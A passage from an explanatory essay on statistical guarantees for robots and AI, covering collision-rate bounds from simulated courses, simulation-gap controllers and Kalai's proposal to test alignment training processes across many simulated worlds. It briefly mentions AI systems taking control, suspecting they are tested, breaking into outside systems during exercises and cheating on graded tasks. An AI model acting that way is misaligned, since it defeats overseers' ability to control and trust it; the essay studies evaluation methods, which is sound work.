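With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training courses,

collision rate on new courses ≤ collision rate on training courses + √((D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P₀, measures how far the data have moved the policy from its starting point. The further a policy moves to fit the training courses, the weaker its guarantee. The table shows the results for δ = 0.01, computed with a somewhat tighter version of the formula.

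| Training courses | Guaranteed success rate | Success rate on 100,000 new courses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The vehicle drives about equally well in every row. More courses mainly improve what the developer can prove.

The guarantee requires the training courses to be independent draws from a single distribution, and new courses to come from the same one. The developer doesn't have to know that distribution or describe the vehicle's physics in equations. The physics and sensors can also be random, as long as the developer can sample that randomness. So the method covers the third test, on new cases from the same generator, but not the fourth.

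Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone with a policy that had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated courses. It got through 18 of 20 real courses, which is encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee covers only courses like the simulated ones, so it doesn't formally apply to the real ones.

An extension allows the new courses to come from a different distribution, if the divergence between the two distributions stays below a known limit. With 5,000 training courses and larger obstacles in the new ones, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the actual rate was about 91.8%. The researchers could calculate the divergence because they had written both generators, but nobody can calculate it for the physical world. If the new distribution includes something the training generator could never produce, the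 divergence is infinite and the method guarantees nothing.

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) splits the gap between training and use into a part due to changes in the environment and a part due to learning from limited data. Its upper bound on the first part grows with the square of the episode length, much like the worst case for imitation learning, and more training episodes don't reduce it. The proof assumes that training episodes are independent, which is not strictly true when an agent's policy depends on its earlier episodes.

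### A guarantee about the average run

Engineers often design a controller from a few equations and then try it in a detailed simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure how far the equations and the simulator differ. Their earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic. They used that method to design a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting position in a simulator with random disturbances. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

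The new method takes the disturbances into account:

1. Choose a dense grid of positions and headings, and a fixed set of speed and turning commands.
2. For each combination, run the simulator for a hundredth of a second, 1,000 times, and average where the robot ends up.
3. Compare this average with the prediction of the equations, and fit a function that gives an upper limit on the difference in every state and for every command. This is the simulation-gap function.
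4. Design a controller that reaches the target and avoids the obstacles even if every prediction is wrong by up to that limit.

The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting position in one simulator. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%.

The formal guarantee, which holds with a probability of 95.95%, is weaker than this result because it covers only the average path. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and drifts randomly to either side. Its average path runs down the middle, so the robot satisfies such a guarantee even if one run in ten scrapes a wall. Sangeerth and colleagues say they want to extend the method to individual paths.

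They also assume that the simulator is close to reality, and they tested the controller only in simulation. The function measures the gap between the equations and the simulator, but not any gap between the simulator and the physical robot, which they plan to measure with real data.

### Testing the training process instead of the model

Some failures are too dangerous to wait for in reality, and hard to find by inspecting a model's outputs. For example, nobody may be able to spot a well-hidden security flaw by reading the code that a model has written. Adam Kalai, in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, proposes a different approach. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, wants to test the program that trains a model instead of the trained model:

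1. Build many simulated worlds, each with its own artificial training data and simulated inhabitants.
2. Run the whole training process from the beginning in each world, which produces a different model each time.
3. Let the simulation continue, and use a program to check for failure, such as the AI taking control.
4. Count the worlds in which the process failed.

If the simulated worlds are independent draws from one distribution, then after 300 worlds without a failure, the chance of failure in the next world from that distribution is probably below 1%. The developer can also observe long-term consequences that would be unacceptable in reality, and a program can check whether the model obeys a rule such as "don't take control". A model that has seen only its own simulated world may also have less reason to suspect that it is being tested, although artificial text written by today's language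 models could carry traces of the real world.

Kalai presented this in a short talk, without a paper or an experiment. The tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) presents simulation and rewinding only as a research direction, listing them among the tools for evaluating future AI and calling the area wide open.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) applies similar statistics to a single finished model, sampling requirements instead of worlds. "Drive safely and comfortably" is hard to write as one formula, but a developer can list many specific requirements, such as stopping fully at stop signs or avoiding rare hazards. Each requirement has its own test data and pass mark, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The developer trains on some requirements and tests on others. The paper's simplest method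 needs about 3,500 fresh requirements, with ten examples of each, to measure the difference between results on the two sets to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence.

### Is the real world like a draw from the simulated ones?

Kalai's key assumption is that the real world is a plausible example from the developer's distribution, because the guarantee concerns the next world drawn from that distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua likewise leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

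The assumption can fail even if the generator produces worlds like ours. Suppose they make up 1% of its output. A sample of 300 worlds then has a 5% chance of containing none of them, so a process that fails in every world like ours could still pass the test. Dividing the overall limit on the failure rate by the share of worlds like ours gives the limit for those worlds, as with the limit C/ν for domain randomisation. If their share is 10%, an overall limit of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 10% in them.

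The worlds could also share an omission, as robot simulators can, because the same developers would build them all, probably with the same language models playing the inhabitants. For example, real people might be easier to manipulate than simulated ones. The tests would also probably use much smaller models, because nobody could afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. Applying the results to a large model would mean extrapolating across model size, which is likely to matter because a more capable model may find ways to fail that a smaller one can't.

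Kalai replies that many varied simulations are still better than one. A developer who relies on a single simulation and gets it wrong has no guarantee at all, while a broad range may catch the problem. Kalai compares this to trying a treatment on many people, or even on animals, before using it on a particular patient. The comparison supports a weaker claim than the theorem. A drug that poisons mice is a good one to avoid, but one that is safe in mice may still harm people, because a patient is not a random draw from a population of mice. Similarly, a training process that fails in many simulated worlds is probably unsafe, but a lack of failures in them does not establish the 1% figure.

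Developers could test part of the assumption by taking training processes whose results they already know and running small versions of them in the simulated worlds. For example, some released models have broken into outside systems during exercises or learned to cheat on graded tasks. If these failures didn't appear in the simulated versions, the worlds would be missing something that matters. If they did appear, that would be some evidence that the worlds resemble reality in those respects, but little evidence about failures that no real model has yet shown.
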